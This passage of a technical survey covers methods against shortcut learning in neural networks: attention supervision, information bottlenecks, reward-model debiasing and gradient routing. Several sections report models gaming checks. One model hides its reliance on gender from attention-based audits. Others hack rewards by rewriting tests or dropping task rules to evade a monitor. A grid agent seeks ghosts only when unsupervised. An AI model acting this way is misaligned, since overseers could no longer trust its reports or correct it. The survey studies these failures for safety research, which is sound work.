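The occupation task is closer to a real audit. The model reads a short biography and predicts whether its subject is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues strengthened this link between gender and occupation by discarding 90% of the female surgeons and 90% of the male non-surgeons. They then forbade attention to words that indicate gender.

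The control scored 95.0%, so most of the task does not require gender. The penalised model still scored 2.4 points higher, a gap much larger than sampling error with 5,037 test biographies. This suggests that the model kept the whole advantage that gender gave it. But the comparison cannot measure how strongly gender affects individual predictions.

The researchers then tested whether the attention weights would mislead people. Three graduate students unfamiliar with the research each judged 50 predictions from each of three recurrent networks. All three networks were about 96% accurate and used gender to make their predictions. The students read biographies with words highlighted according to the attention weights, and said whether they thought gender had influenced each prediction. After each network's set, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions.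 The students saw the three sets in different orders.

| Attention weights | Judged influenced by gender | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 3.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Earlier method that pushes weights far from the original ones | 0% | 1.00 |

The earlier method usually put nearly all the weight on one uninformative word, which made the students suspicious. The penalty left the highlights on plausible words such as "medicine". Three students are too few to estimate how often professional auditors would make this mistake, and these students had been told that the highlighted words were thought to be responsible for the predictions. Even so, the study shows that an attention map trained with the penalty can look convincing while hiding the cue of most concern.

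### Training attention towards the right words

Other researchers train a model to attend to evidence that people consider relevant, often called a *rationale*, and many report better predictions. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019) were among the first to report this for text. In *Saliency Learning*, they trained a model's explanations to match human annotations.

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) describes a well-controlled experiment on a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models often learn to guess the answer from the second sentence alone. The researchers trained three attention heads in BERT's last layer to focus on words that people had used to explain the right answers.

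Averaged over 25 random seeds, accuracy rose from 89.77% to 90.17% on ordinary test questions, and from 79.36% to 80.15% on questions that a model using only the second sentence gets wrong. It also rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a different dataset, but not on a deliberately difficult one. When the researchers shuffled the target weights among the words, accuracy fell to 89.50%, lower than with ordinary training. The gain therefore depended on which words the targets marked, unlike the gain in the picture-question models in the previous section.

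The gain could still have come from something other than greater reliance on those words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked this for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They trained its last-layer attention to focus on words marked as evidence, then measured each word's importance in several other ways. The table shows how well each measure ranked the marked words above the rest, with 100 being a perfect score.

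| Measure of importance | Ordinary training | Last-layer attention trained | Attention across all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Input gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| DecompX, which follows contributions through the whole network | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

Training the last layer's attention greatly improved that layer's map and barely changed the other two measures. The model still did slightly better on reviews from other sources, partly because fewer training runs generalised badly. The last column shows a model whose attention, combined across all layers, had to match the marked words closely. All the measures improved, so this model probably relied more on the marked words, but its score on the original test fell from 94.4 to 91.1 and it did worse on reviews from other sources. In these experiments, greater reliance on the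 marked words did not accompany better predictions.

Some studies judge success largely by the model's attention map. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, raised the overlap score between BERT's attention and human rationales from 0.130 to 0.539, but accuracy rose only from 69.0% to 69.6%. Deleting the words each model highlighted lowered its confidence by 0.447 after ordinary training and by 0.417 after attention training, so the new highlights were no more influential than the old ones. *CAMAL* (2026) likewise measures alignment by the overlap between attention and marked image regions, for both classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents.

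The targets can also be unreliable. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annotators of the same English hate-speech data agreed only moderately on which words mattered (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When Muscato, Chen and colleagues reran Eilertsen and colleagues' method with randomly sampled words as targets, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.9% in English but stayed at 90.4% in Portuguese. They used a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

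### Human gaze in games and robotics

Recording where experts look while they act requires little extra effort from them. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used this gaze data to discourage networks from relying on a shortcut that de Haan and colleagues had added to Atari games, an on-screen indicator of the expert's previous action. The networks lack the attention weights described above, so they were trained to make activity in the last convolutional layer strongest where the expert looked.

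Across 15 games with the indicator, this improved behaviour in actual play, raising scores by an average of 27% over ordinary behavioural cloning. The recovery was often partial. In Demon Attack, the score rose from 263 to 437, compared with 734 for ordinary cloning without the indicator, and in Road Runner it did not rise. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method does not address the copycat problem, which involves cues spread over time.

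*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Twenty people operated a robot while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on its camera feed. During training, a penalty drew the model's attention towards those places. Over 18 real tasks with 100 trials each, the success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%.

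Half the trials changed the scene, for example by moving objects or adding distractors. The gain was 10 points in these trials and 11 in familiar scenes. Gaze probably helped the robot learn the tasks in general, because the gain should have been larger in the changed scenes if gaze had mainly removed shortcuts that fail there. The content of the gaze also mattered. On six of the tasks, success was 73.5% with real gaze, 59.5% with no attention training, 55.5% with targets at the centre of the image and 49.5% with uniform targets. Multiplying the weight of the penalty by ten lowered success from 73.5% to 58.0%, and the strongest setting lowered it to 38.0%.

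*ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives its attention targets without human gaze data. It blurs or masks parts of the image, measures how much worse a trained robot policy then predicts the expert's action, and trains the policy's attention towards the parts that matter most to the prediction. Average success on four high-precision tasks rose from 77.0% to 91.5%. Like the method of Ismail and colleagues, however, it might strengthen a shortcut that the policy already relies on.

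In *Gaze on the Prize*, Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025) train reinforcement-learning agents to focus on whatever distinguishes similar images that led to different rewards. Their agents learned simulated robot tasks with up to 2.52 times less experience. But the training signal comes from the reward, so in the original CoinRun levels it could not teach an agent to focus on the coin rather than the end of the level.

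### A robot that attends to one place and reaches for another

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a cue-conflict test of *π*<sub>0.5</sub>, the robot model that Pani and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both started from. The test, run in simulation, swapped the requested object with another, so that the object's name and its location in training indicated different places. Attention from the words naming the object followed it to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one and reached the moved object in only 29 of 200 trials.

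The instruction can affect the arm's movement directly, or it can change how the model represents the image, which then guides the arm. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the pathway through the image, the arm never reached the moved object. Blocking the direct pathway improved the behaviour substantially, and the arm reached the object in 64 trials, although attention to the object in the part of the model that generates actions hardly changed.

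When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct pathway left 199 of 200 reaches intact, so success in familiar scenes had hidden the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first pathway and suppressed the second while the model was running, with no further training. This raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% on a larger set of trials with moved objects.

### When attention supervision helps

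The results differ partly because the tasks differ. In Pruthi and colleagues' film-review task, the permitted words were useless, so a model could do the task and avoid the penalty only by using the forbidden words while giving them tiny attention weights. In the games and robot tasks, the objects that people look at are usually enough to choose the right action, so a model can do both by relying on those objects. That makes a real change in behaviour possible but doesn't guarantee it. The occupation model could reach 95% accuracy without gender, but it still used gender to gain another two points.

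Attention supervision gives a model a useful hint when the intended feature is enough for the task and the targets mark it reliably. A weak penalty is safer if the targets may be incomplete. Testing for a benefit requires removing or changing the cue and comparing the model's performance with that of a model trained on shuffled or uninformative targets. Even then, higher task success may come from better skill or reliance on a different cue, so it is weak evidence about whether the agent's goal has changed.

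If training rewarded the model for producing a particular attention map, that map is not evidence that the model's rule changed. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector would expose some of the workarounds, but not the model's use of information from neighbouring words. A more direct test for the occupation model is to swap "Ms" and "Mr", along with the matching pronouns, in otherwise identical biographies and count how many predictions change.

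## Limiting how much information reaches the decision

An information bottleneck limits how much information a network's internal representation carries about the input. Unlike masks, explanation penalties and attention penalties, it does not require someone to specify which part of the input is forbidden. Instead, training drops whatever information helps least with prediction. Shortcuts usually help a great deal, so the bottleneck tends to keep them.

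### Counting bits

The entropy of a quantity *Y* measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*(*y*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*).

A label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

Suppose a shortcut always matches this label in training. Knowing the shortcut leaves no uncertainty about the label, so the shortcut carries 1 bit of information about it. An intended feature that matches the label 90% of the time leaves −0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits.

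### What the objective keeps

Let *Z* be the representation that the network computes from the input *X*. In the form given in *Observations Meet Actions* (2025), training with an information bottleneck minimises

*β* *I*(*X*; *Z*) − *I*(*Z*; *Y*).

The first term adds *β* to the total for each bit of information about the input, and the second subtracts from the total for each bit about the label. Lower totals are better. The table applies this to the example with *β* = 0.1 and an added background. The background has eight equally common patterns, so it carries 3 bits, but it is unrelated to the label or the other features.

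| What *Z* keeps | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intended feature | 1 | 0.53 | −0.43 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 1 | −0.90 |
| Shortcut and intended feature | 1.47 | 1 | −0.85 |
| Shortcut and background | 4 | 1 | −0.60 |

For any *β* between 0 and 1, keeping only the shortcut gives the best score. Everything *Z* carries about the label comes from the input, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) is at least as large as *I*(*Z*; *Y*), and the objective is at least (*β* − 1) *I*(*Z*; *Y*). The lowest possible value is therefore *β* − 1, which *Z* reaches by carrying only the label, and in training the label is identical to the shortcut. If *β* is above 1, the best representation is empty, so changing *β* does not help.

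The bottleneck can make matters worse. Without it (*β* = 0), keeping the shortcut alone scores the same as keeping both features, so the objective doesn't favor discarding the intended one. With it, keeping both scores worse. If developers later obtained data in which the shortcut fails, they could retrain just the last layer of a network that had kept both features, but a network that had kept only the shortcut would have to learn the intended feature again.

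If the intended feature also matched the label perfectly, it would have the same value as the shortcut in every training example, so the objective would be the same whichever one the network used. Mutual information also does not depend on how hard a feature is to compute, so any tendency to learn one rather than the other would have to come from the network and the way it learns.

The bottleneck does remove the background, which adds 0.3 to the compression penalty and brings no benefit. This can be valuable. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Drop-Bottleneck*, consider agents that explore by seeking novel observations. A television that changes channel at random can badly disrupt these agents because it keeps producing new images. Their method learns a separate probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of dropping each feature *X*<sub>i</sub> and penalizes the sum of *H*(*X*<sub>i</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>),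 so keeping a feature that varies a lot adds more to the penalty. The method achieved the best results of its time in noisy 3D mazes with rare rewards. But it drops features that are redundant for the prediction as well as irrelevant ones, so it could drop the intended feature in the table, which is redundant once the shortcut is present.

### The variational form

Mutual information is very hard to calculate for large inputs such as images, so developers usually minimise an approximation called the variational information bottleneck:

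*L* = E[−log *q*(*y* | *z*) + *β* KL(*p*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *q*(*z*))].

Here E is the average over the training data and the injected noise. The encoder *p*(*z* | *x*) turns an input into a mean and a spread, then draws *z* at random from the bell curve with that mean and spread. The decoder *q*(*y* | *z*) predicts the label from *z*, and the first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's bell curve is from a fixed one, *q*(*z*), usually with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An encoder that outputs this fixed curve for every input makes this term zero, but then *z* is pure noise. To distinguish inputs, the encoder has to move the mean or change the spread, and either change makes the term larger than zero.

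If *z* is a single number with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the divergence is (*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²)/2. Encoding a two-valued cue as means of 1 and −1, with *σ* = 0.5, gives a divergence of 0.82 in natural-log units, or 1.18 bits, although the cue carries at most 1 bit. The second term can overstate the information in this way because it is an upper bound. It also penalizes information without capping it, so a network can exceed any intended limit if the extra information improves its predictions enough.

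Some methods can be interpreted as using a bottleneck, but they optimise only part of the bottleneck objective. *JEDI* (2026) builds an agent around a network that predicts representations of future observations. The network's prediction loss is part of a bottleneck objective, but optimising the full objective would require an additional term.

### Adding a bottleneck to a reinforcement-learning agent

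An actor-critic agent has a policy, the actor, and a value estimate, the critic. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, added a bottleneck to such an agent. Reinforcement learning supplies no correct labels, so they used the agent's own actions in place of *Y*, weighting each by its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. The loss is

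*L* = *L*<sub>policy</sub> + *λ*<sub>V</sub> *L*<sub>value</sub> − *λ*<sub>H</sub> *H* + *β* *L*<sub>KL</sub>.

The first term makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, given *z*. The second trains the critic, which also receives *z* instead of the full observation. The entropy *H* of the actions keeps the agent exploring, and the last term penalizes the information that *z* carries about the observation. Igl and colleagues argued that limiting information should help most early in training, when an agent has seen few states and accidental correlations are common. They acknowledged that compression does not guarantee robustness when the data change.

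The bottleneck limits information by adding noise, which can harm reinforcement learning because the agent collects its own training data. Noise can cause a bad action that ends an episode before the agent reaches the reward. The update weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data, and separate noise in the two policies makes this ratio erratic. Noise in the critic also makes the training signal for both actor and critic less reliable.

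Their remedy, *selective noise injection*, replaces the random *z* with its mean when the agent collects data and when the critic estimates values. The policy update then mixes a version with noise and a version without. The noise-free version alone amounts to a penalty on the size of the network's activations, and in CoinRun an equal mix worked better. Because the agent acts on the mean without noise, small differences in the mean could carry details that the noise would have hidden, so this bottleneck does not give the guarantee that a mask gives.

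### What the CoinRun result measured

Igl and colleagues first tested agents in a grid world where the agent must pass through one to three rooms to reach a green square. The layout changes every episode. The agent with the bottleneck and selective noise solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. Agents without a bottleneck solved less than 3% of two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts.

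In CoinRun, the agents trained on 500 levels and were tested on new levels of the highest difficulty. All the agents in the main comparison used weight decay, which discourages large parameters, and trained on randomly altered images. Adding dropout or batch normalisation, two common techniques that inject noise, lowered test performance, but adding the bottleneck with selective noise raised it clearly above the previous best. Without weight decay and altered images, the agent with the bottleneck learned faster but eventually overfitted.

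These test levels were new draws from the same game, and the paper does not report moving the coin. An agent that tended to move right would have scored as well as one that sought the coin. The result therefore shows transfer to new levels but does not show which goal the agent learned. Koch and colleagues published their test with a moved coin two years later.

The bit calculation suggests that a bottleneck would not have helped with a moved coin. While the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent can choose good actions without representing it, so compression favours dropping it. Another experiment by Igl and colleagues supports this. In their classification task, two patterns in each input revealed the class, but only one of them also appeared in the test data. The bottleneck was better than the other techniques at finding this shared pattern, especially with little data. The shared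 pattern was also more general, since the misleading one came in more variants. In CoinRun, "move right" is the general rule, so a bottleneck would probably favour that shortcut.

### Limiting how much a policy uses its stated goal

A bottleneck can also act on one part of the input. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, studied agents that receive a goal *G*, such as a place to reach, along with the current state *S*. Training maximises the expected reward minus

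*β* *I*(*A*; *G* | *S*),

where the mutual information is the number of bits that the action *A* reveals about the goal to someone who already knows the state. In a corridor with one way forward, the action is the same for every goal and reveals nothing. At a junction where two equally likely goals lie in opposite directions, an action that follows the goal reveals 1 bit.

Goyal and colleagues call places like the junction *decision states*, and find them by checking where the policy uses information about the goal. In a new environment, the agent can then explore by heading for likely decision states. *IR-VIC* (2019) finds similar places without external rewards or goals, and reports comparable or better performance on later tasks.

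The stated goal is a cue in the agent's input, and it can differ from the goal the agent pursues. Making the policy depend less on this cue could even cause goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the goal is on the left of the junction in 90% of training episodes, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. Following the stated goal scores 1 − 0.47*β*, because the action then reveals 0.47 bits about the goal and *β* is the penalty per bit. Always going left scores 0.9, with no information penalty. If *β* is above about 0.21, always going left scores higher, and an agent trained this way could competently go left when told to go right.

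### Hiding information from the demonstrator

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) limited the information available to the human expert instead of the model. In the robot task, people controlled an arm that inserts a shaped peg into a matching hole, seeing the scene through cameras on the arm. For the blindfolded demonstrations, software covered the hole in the images they saw, but the recorded training data kept the full images.

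An expert who can see the hole inserts the peg directly. A blindfolded expert has to feel around for the right position, and this searching also works on other shapes. The table shows success rates for policies trained on square and star pegs, with 24 attempts per shape.

| Expert's view | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
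| Heavy noise | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole covered | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The experts succeeded only 58% of the time under heavy noise, so the restriction has to leave the task feasible. Blindfolding also improved transfer to new levels in two maze games. In one of these, Zisselman and colleagues gave the ordinary method enough extra demonstrations to match the blindfolded method's number of recorded steps, but it still overfitted.

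They also prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one on new tasks. One term grows with √(*I*/*m*), where *I* is the information about the particular task that enters the expert's decisions and *m* is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving the information reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. Both kinds of expert were trying to insert the peg, so the experiment shows that the policy learned a more general skill, not a different goal.

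### Data from several environments

When two features always agree, data from different sources can sometimes separate them, while more data of the same kind cannot. Suppose half the training images come from clinic A, where the shortcut always matches the label, and half from clinic B, where it matches 90% of the time. The intended feature matches 90% of the time in both. In the combined data, the shortcut matches 95% of the time and carries 0.71 bits about the label, compared with 0.53 for the intended feature. A bottleneck with room for only one feature would therefore still keep the shortcut.

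Developers can also require *invariance*, meaning that the relationship between the representation and the label must be the same in every environment. In this example, the shortcut fails this requirement because it is more reliable in clinic A than in clinic B, and a representation that combines the shortcut with the intended feature fails for the same reason. The intended feature meets the requirement with or without the irrelevant background, and the bottleneck then removes the background.

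The method works only if the shortcut's reliability differs between environments. If the shortcut matched the label perfectly in both clinics, it would also meet the requirement. The requirement can also exclude the intended feature, for instance if one clinic labels its images less carefully than the other. As with moving the coin in some CoinRun levels, the additional evidence about what the designers intended comes from the varied data, not from the compression.

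### Bottlenecks in reward models

Recent work applies bottlenecks to reward models, which learn from pairs of answers and a record of which one people preferred. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, present InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each pair into a representation *S* and maximises

*I*(*S*; *Y*) − *β* *I*(*X*; *S* | *Y*),

where *X* is the pair of answers and *Y* is the preference. The second term counts information about the answers beyond what the preference itself accounts for. They then trained language models by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from InfoRM, and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of models trained on a standard reward model.

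With Qwen2.5-7B and prompts that test harmlessness, InfoRM won 69.7% of its comparisons with the standard method and lost 5.9%. When the standard method also used a common penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to those it gave before reinforcement learning, InfoRM won 29.7% and lost 37.8%. On prompts that test helpfulness, InfoRM still won 62.1% and lost 14.7% against the standard method with this penalty.

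Two papers compared InfoRM with their own competing methods. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 40% of the training data, mostly in preferred answers, then measured accuracy on pairs where the worse answer began with the phrase. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with a different opening phrase. Both papers also trained language models with the resulting rewards.

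| Test | Standard reward model | InfoRM | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: accuracy when the worse answer flatters | 82.6% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Yang and colleagues: accuracy lost because of the phrase | 11.4 points | 4.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Li and colleagues: average over nine benchmarks after reinforcement learning (62.8% before) | 63.3% | 62.8% | 66.2% |
| Yang and colleagues: maths accuracy after reinforcement learning (66.9% before) | 67.8% | 48.0% | 74.0% |

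InfoRM clearly resisted the planted phrases, although nobody had specified what it should ignore. This is consistent with the worked example because the phrases predicted the preference only weakly. In Li and colleagues' altered data, the phrase appeared in the preferred answer with 70% probability. If exactly one answer in each altered pair contained it, knowing which one did gave only 0.12 bits of information about the preference. A bottleneck can drop such a cue and lose little predictive information, but it would probably keep one that predicted the preference almost perfectly.

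In Yang and colleagues' maths experiment, InfoRM ranked pairs of answers nearly as accurately as the standard reward model (66.1% against 67.9%), but the language model trained on InfoRM's scores by reinforcement learning lost almost 19 percentage points. It had learned to produce answers that scored well but were wrong. Tuning may explain part of this, since researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. But the gap between the two measures also shows that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs poorly predicts what a language model will learn from the reward.

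### Naming the bias after all

Li and colleagues argue that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias, because its objective does not refer to that bias. Their method specifies an attribute *b*, such as which answer is longer, and penalises information about *b* in the reward model's predictions. A small second network learns to predict *b* from the reward model's internal activity, and its predictions are used to estimate an upper bound on that information. Training then reduces the estimate.

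On a standard test set, this lowered the correlation between an answer's length and its reward from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared. Most of the correlation remained, though some of it may be legitimate if longer answers in the test set are often better. The preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average, so the original correlation was not simply a pattern carried over from that data.

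Correcting for a named bias again leaves out any proxy that nobody has listed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for biases in learning from preferences and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues try to keep the reward from changing with irrelevant attributes, such as length, without naming those attributes. They call this aim *causal invariance*, though their method does not compare several environments. Their model divides its representation into a part that determines the reward and a part meant for the irrelevant attributes. An adversary is trained to predict people's preferences from the second part, while the model is trained to make those predictions fail. This does not stop the first part from encoding length. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the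 objective favours keeping it there. The model's rewards nevertheless varied little with length in their maths tests, although the objective does not guarantee this.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can recover the wanted variables from data, even without a measured stand-in for the unwanted ones. The proof assumes a model of how the wanted and unwanted variables generate the text.

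## Controlling which parts of a network training can change

Hiding a concept from a language model is harder than hiding an object from a maze agent. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict words from their context in a huge body of text. If developers later delete "virus" from a passage about fever, contagion and vaccines, the model can easily infer the missing word. Deleting whole documents can fail too. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, point out that a model might learn enough from general biology to help make a biological weapon, and that deleting all general biology texts would make the model useless for biology.

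Sometimes the training data contain nothing obvious to delete. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced this effect by training a model to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model picks up malign intent from such answers and shifts away from its usual helpful character. The model already had the concept of a malicious assistant, so masking its inputs would not have removed that concept.

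Developers can instead leave the input alone and limit what training changes inside the network.

### Gradient routing

Ordinary training works backwards from the loss to calculate how each parameter should change. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these changes, depending on the training example. If *v* is a value computed inside the network and the values *u* depend directly on it, the modified gradient for example *i* is

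*g*<sub>i</sub>(*v*) = Σ<sub>u</sub> *α*<sub>i</sub>(*v*, *u*) *g*<sub>i</sub>(*u*) ∂*u*/∂*v*.

Setting every *α* to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 stops the example from changing the network through that connection. The masks do not affect the model's output on the example, because the blocked parts still help compute it.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use the following procedure.

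1. Label some of the examples that teach the unwanted capability.
2. Add new neurons to some of the network's layers.
3. Train the whole network, but on labelled examples stop or slow learning in the original neurons of those layers.
4. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on wanted data to repair the damage.

Routing helps when labels are incomplete, because the new neurons can also learn from unlabelled examples, an effect Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. If the labels were perfect, developers could delete the labelled data instead.

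A simplified, invented model shows how it might work. Let *a* and *b* be the contributions of the original and new neurons to a skill, which the network has fully learned when *a* + *b* = 1. Both start at zero and are trained on the remaining error with the same learning rate. Labelled examples change only *b*, while unlabelled ones change both. If a share *s* of the examples is labelled, *a* grows at 1 − *s* times the speed of *b*, so training ends with *a* = (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

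| Examples with labels | Skill left after filtering out labelled data | Skill left after routing and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 33% |
| 90% | 100% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, filtering leaves the whole skill intact because the remaining examples eventually teach it to the original neurons. With routing, the new neurons have already reduced the error, so the original ones have less to learn.

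Absorption can also extend to related concepts. Cloud and colleagues routed learning about the word "California" to a single number in a language model's internal representation. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an improved version of gradient routing and reports that unlabelled examples mostly changed the parameters reserved for the unwanted knowledge.

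### Unlearning and its cost

Cloud and colleagues tested the procedure on a small model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove its ability to predict the 20% of stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands. When some of these stories lacked labels, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 forest stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Retraining undid most of the effect of a standard method that corrupts a finished model's representations of the unwanted text.

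Routing made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. The harm was also clear in a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on texts related to biological weapons (by 1.69).

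A short repair on ordinary text fixed most of the general damage. After the researchers then retrained the model on two of the weapons-related texts, its loss on texts of that kind was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The gap was nearly as large when they excluded the 20 routed words, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But retraining on two texts is a weak attack, and prediction loss measures what a model knows, not what it would do with that knowledge.

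### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment comes closer to testing which goal an agent pursues. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost, each placed at random, and the episode ends when it reaches either one. The designers want it to reach diamonds, but the supervisor can tell what a square contains only some of the time. The agent can see when the supervisor can tell.

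In ordinary training, the agent received −1 for reaching a ghost that the supervisor could identify and +1 for reaching anything else. It learned to avoid ghosts under supervision and to seek nearby ghosts otherwise. Hiding the cue that indicated supervision would not have helped much. If the supervisor could identify ghosts on 1% of squares, the agent would earn an average of 0.98 for reaching a ghost and 1 for reaching a diamond, so an agent that preferred short paths would usually go to whichever was nearer.

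For gradient routing, the researchers gave the agent two small subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that set how much each contributed. When the supervisor could identify the square the agent reached, training updated only the matching expert and taught the gate to select it. In other episodes, training updated the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the gate to use the diamond expert.

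The resulting agent preferred diamonds in new layouts, even when the supervisor could identify neither square. It did better than the alternatives when only 1% of squares were identifiable, and at 5% it matched agents trained with six times as much supervision. Agents trained only on the labelled episodes failed to learn, however long training continued. Agents did eventually learn from a similarly reduced set of episodes when the supervisor could identify every square they reached, so a lack of data did not cause the failure.

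The objects' positions were random, so the agent's choices are evidence about which object it pursued. But the test included only two candidate goals, both known in advance, and the diamond expert had to be able to navigate on its own. The researchers scored the agents at the end of training, so the results don't show whether the preference would survive further training.

### Reward hacking in language models

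*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way the developers did not intend. The researchers froze a pretrained model and added two sets of neurons. When a monitor flagged an answer as a hack, training on that answer updated only one set, at double strength. Training on all other answers updated both sets. After training, the researchers deleted the set that had been updated on flagged answers.

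The monitor never changed the reward, which matters because penalizing flagged answers can teach a model to avoid detection, whether the monitor reads outputs or internal activity.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returned both its solution and the code that tested the solution. The monitor could detect a test rewritten to pass automatically, but not other hacks, such as removing the rule that each number may appear only once.

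| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Trained with a penalty for flagged answers | about 26% |
| Trained with the added neurons but no routing, after deletion | about 22% |
| Trained with routing, before deletion | up to 38% |
| Trained with routing, after deletion | 1.6% |

The penalised model stopped rewriting the test and removed the rule instead. The routed model kept its improvement at the task after deletion. It solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model in a version of the task that did not allow hacking.

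Absorption may not explain this result. The routed model could already earn full reward with detectable hacks, so finding others would have added little. Undetectable hacks also did not become more common during training. In exploratory experiments with small models, Ward and colleagues did not find the clear separation of updates reported in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

Models often learned the task less well with routing than with a reward penalty. Routing can also fail completely if the model produces only hacks, because training then has no honest answers to reinforce. Deleting the neurons that learn detectable hacks removes undetectable hacks only if the same neurons also learn those.

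The researchers also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of coding work. Half the examples contained hacks, and a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to hack, the fine-tuned model did so in none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30% for both the model before fine-tuning and one trained on perfectly filtered data. This result comes from one training run per method, and it doesn't show whether the change in behaviour would survive retraining on tasks that reward hacking.

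### Separate modules for sensitive knowledge

In July 2026, researchers at the company AE Studio, working with the AI developer Anthropic, reported a form of gradient routing for pretraining in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). Their method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject, so a provider could, for example, switch on virology only for approved laboratories. Anthropic explains that training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not change the knowledge stored in it.

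When the model trains on virology text, the main network and the virology module predict the next word together. Every batch of this text updates the module, but only some batches (half in the main experiment) also update the main network. General text always updates the main network, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the network works with or without the modules.

Roland and colleagues measure what a model knows about a subject by finding how far into training an ordinary model, trained on everything, reached the same prediction loss on that subject. A *compute ratio* of 0.6 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. The ratio for a removed subject does not fall to zero, because general knowledge of language also helps to predict specialised text.

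The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a subject's module reduced the model's knowledge of that subject about as much as never training on it. Filtering the training data required a separate training run for each of five combinations of subjects, while a single run of the modular model covered all five.

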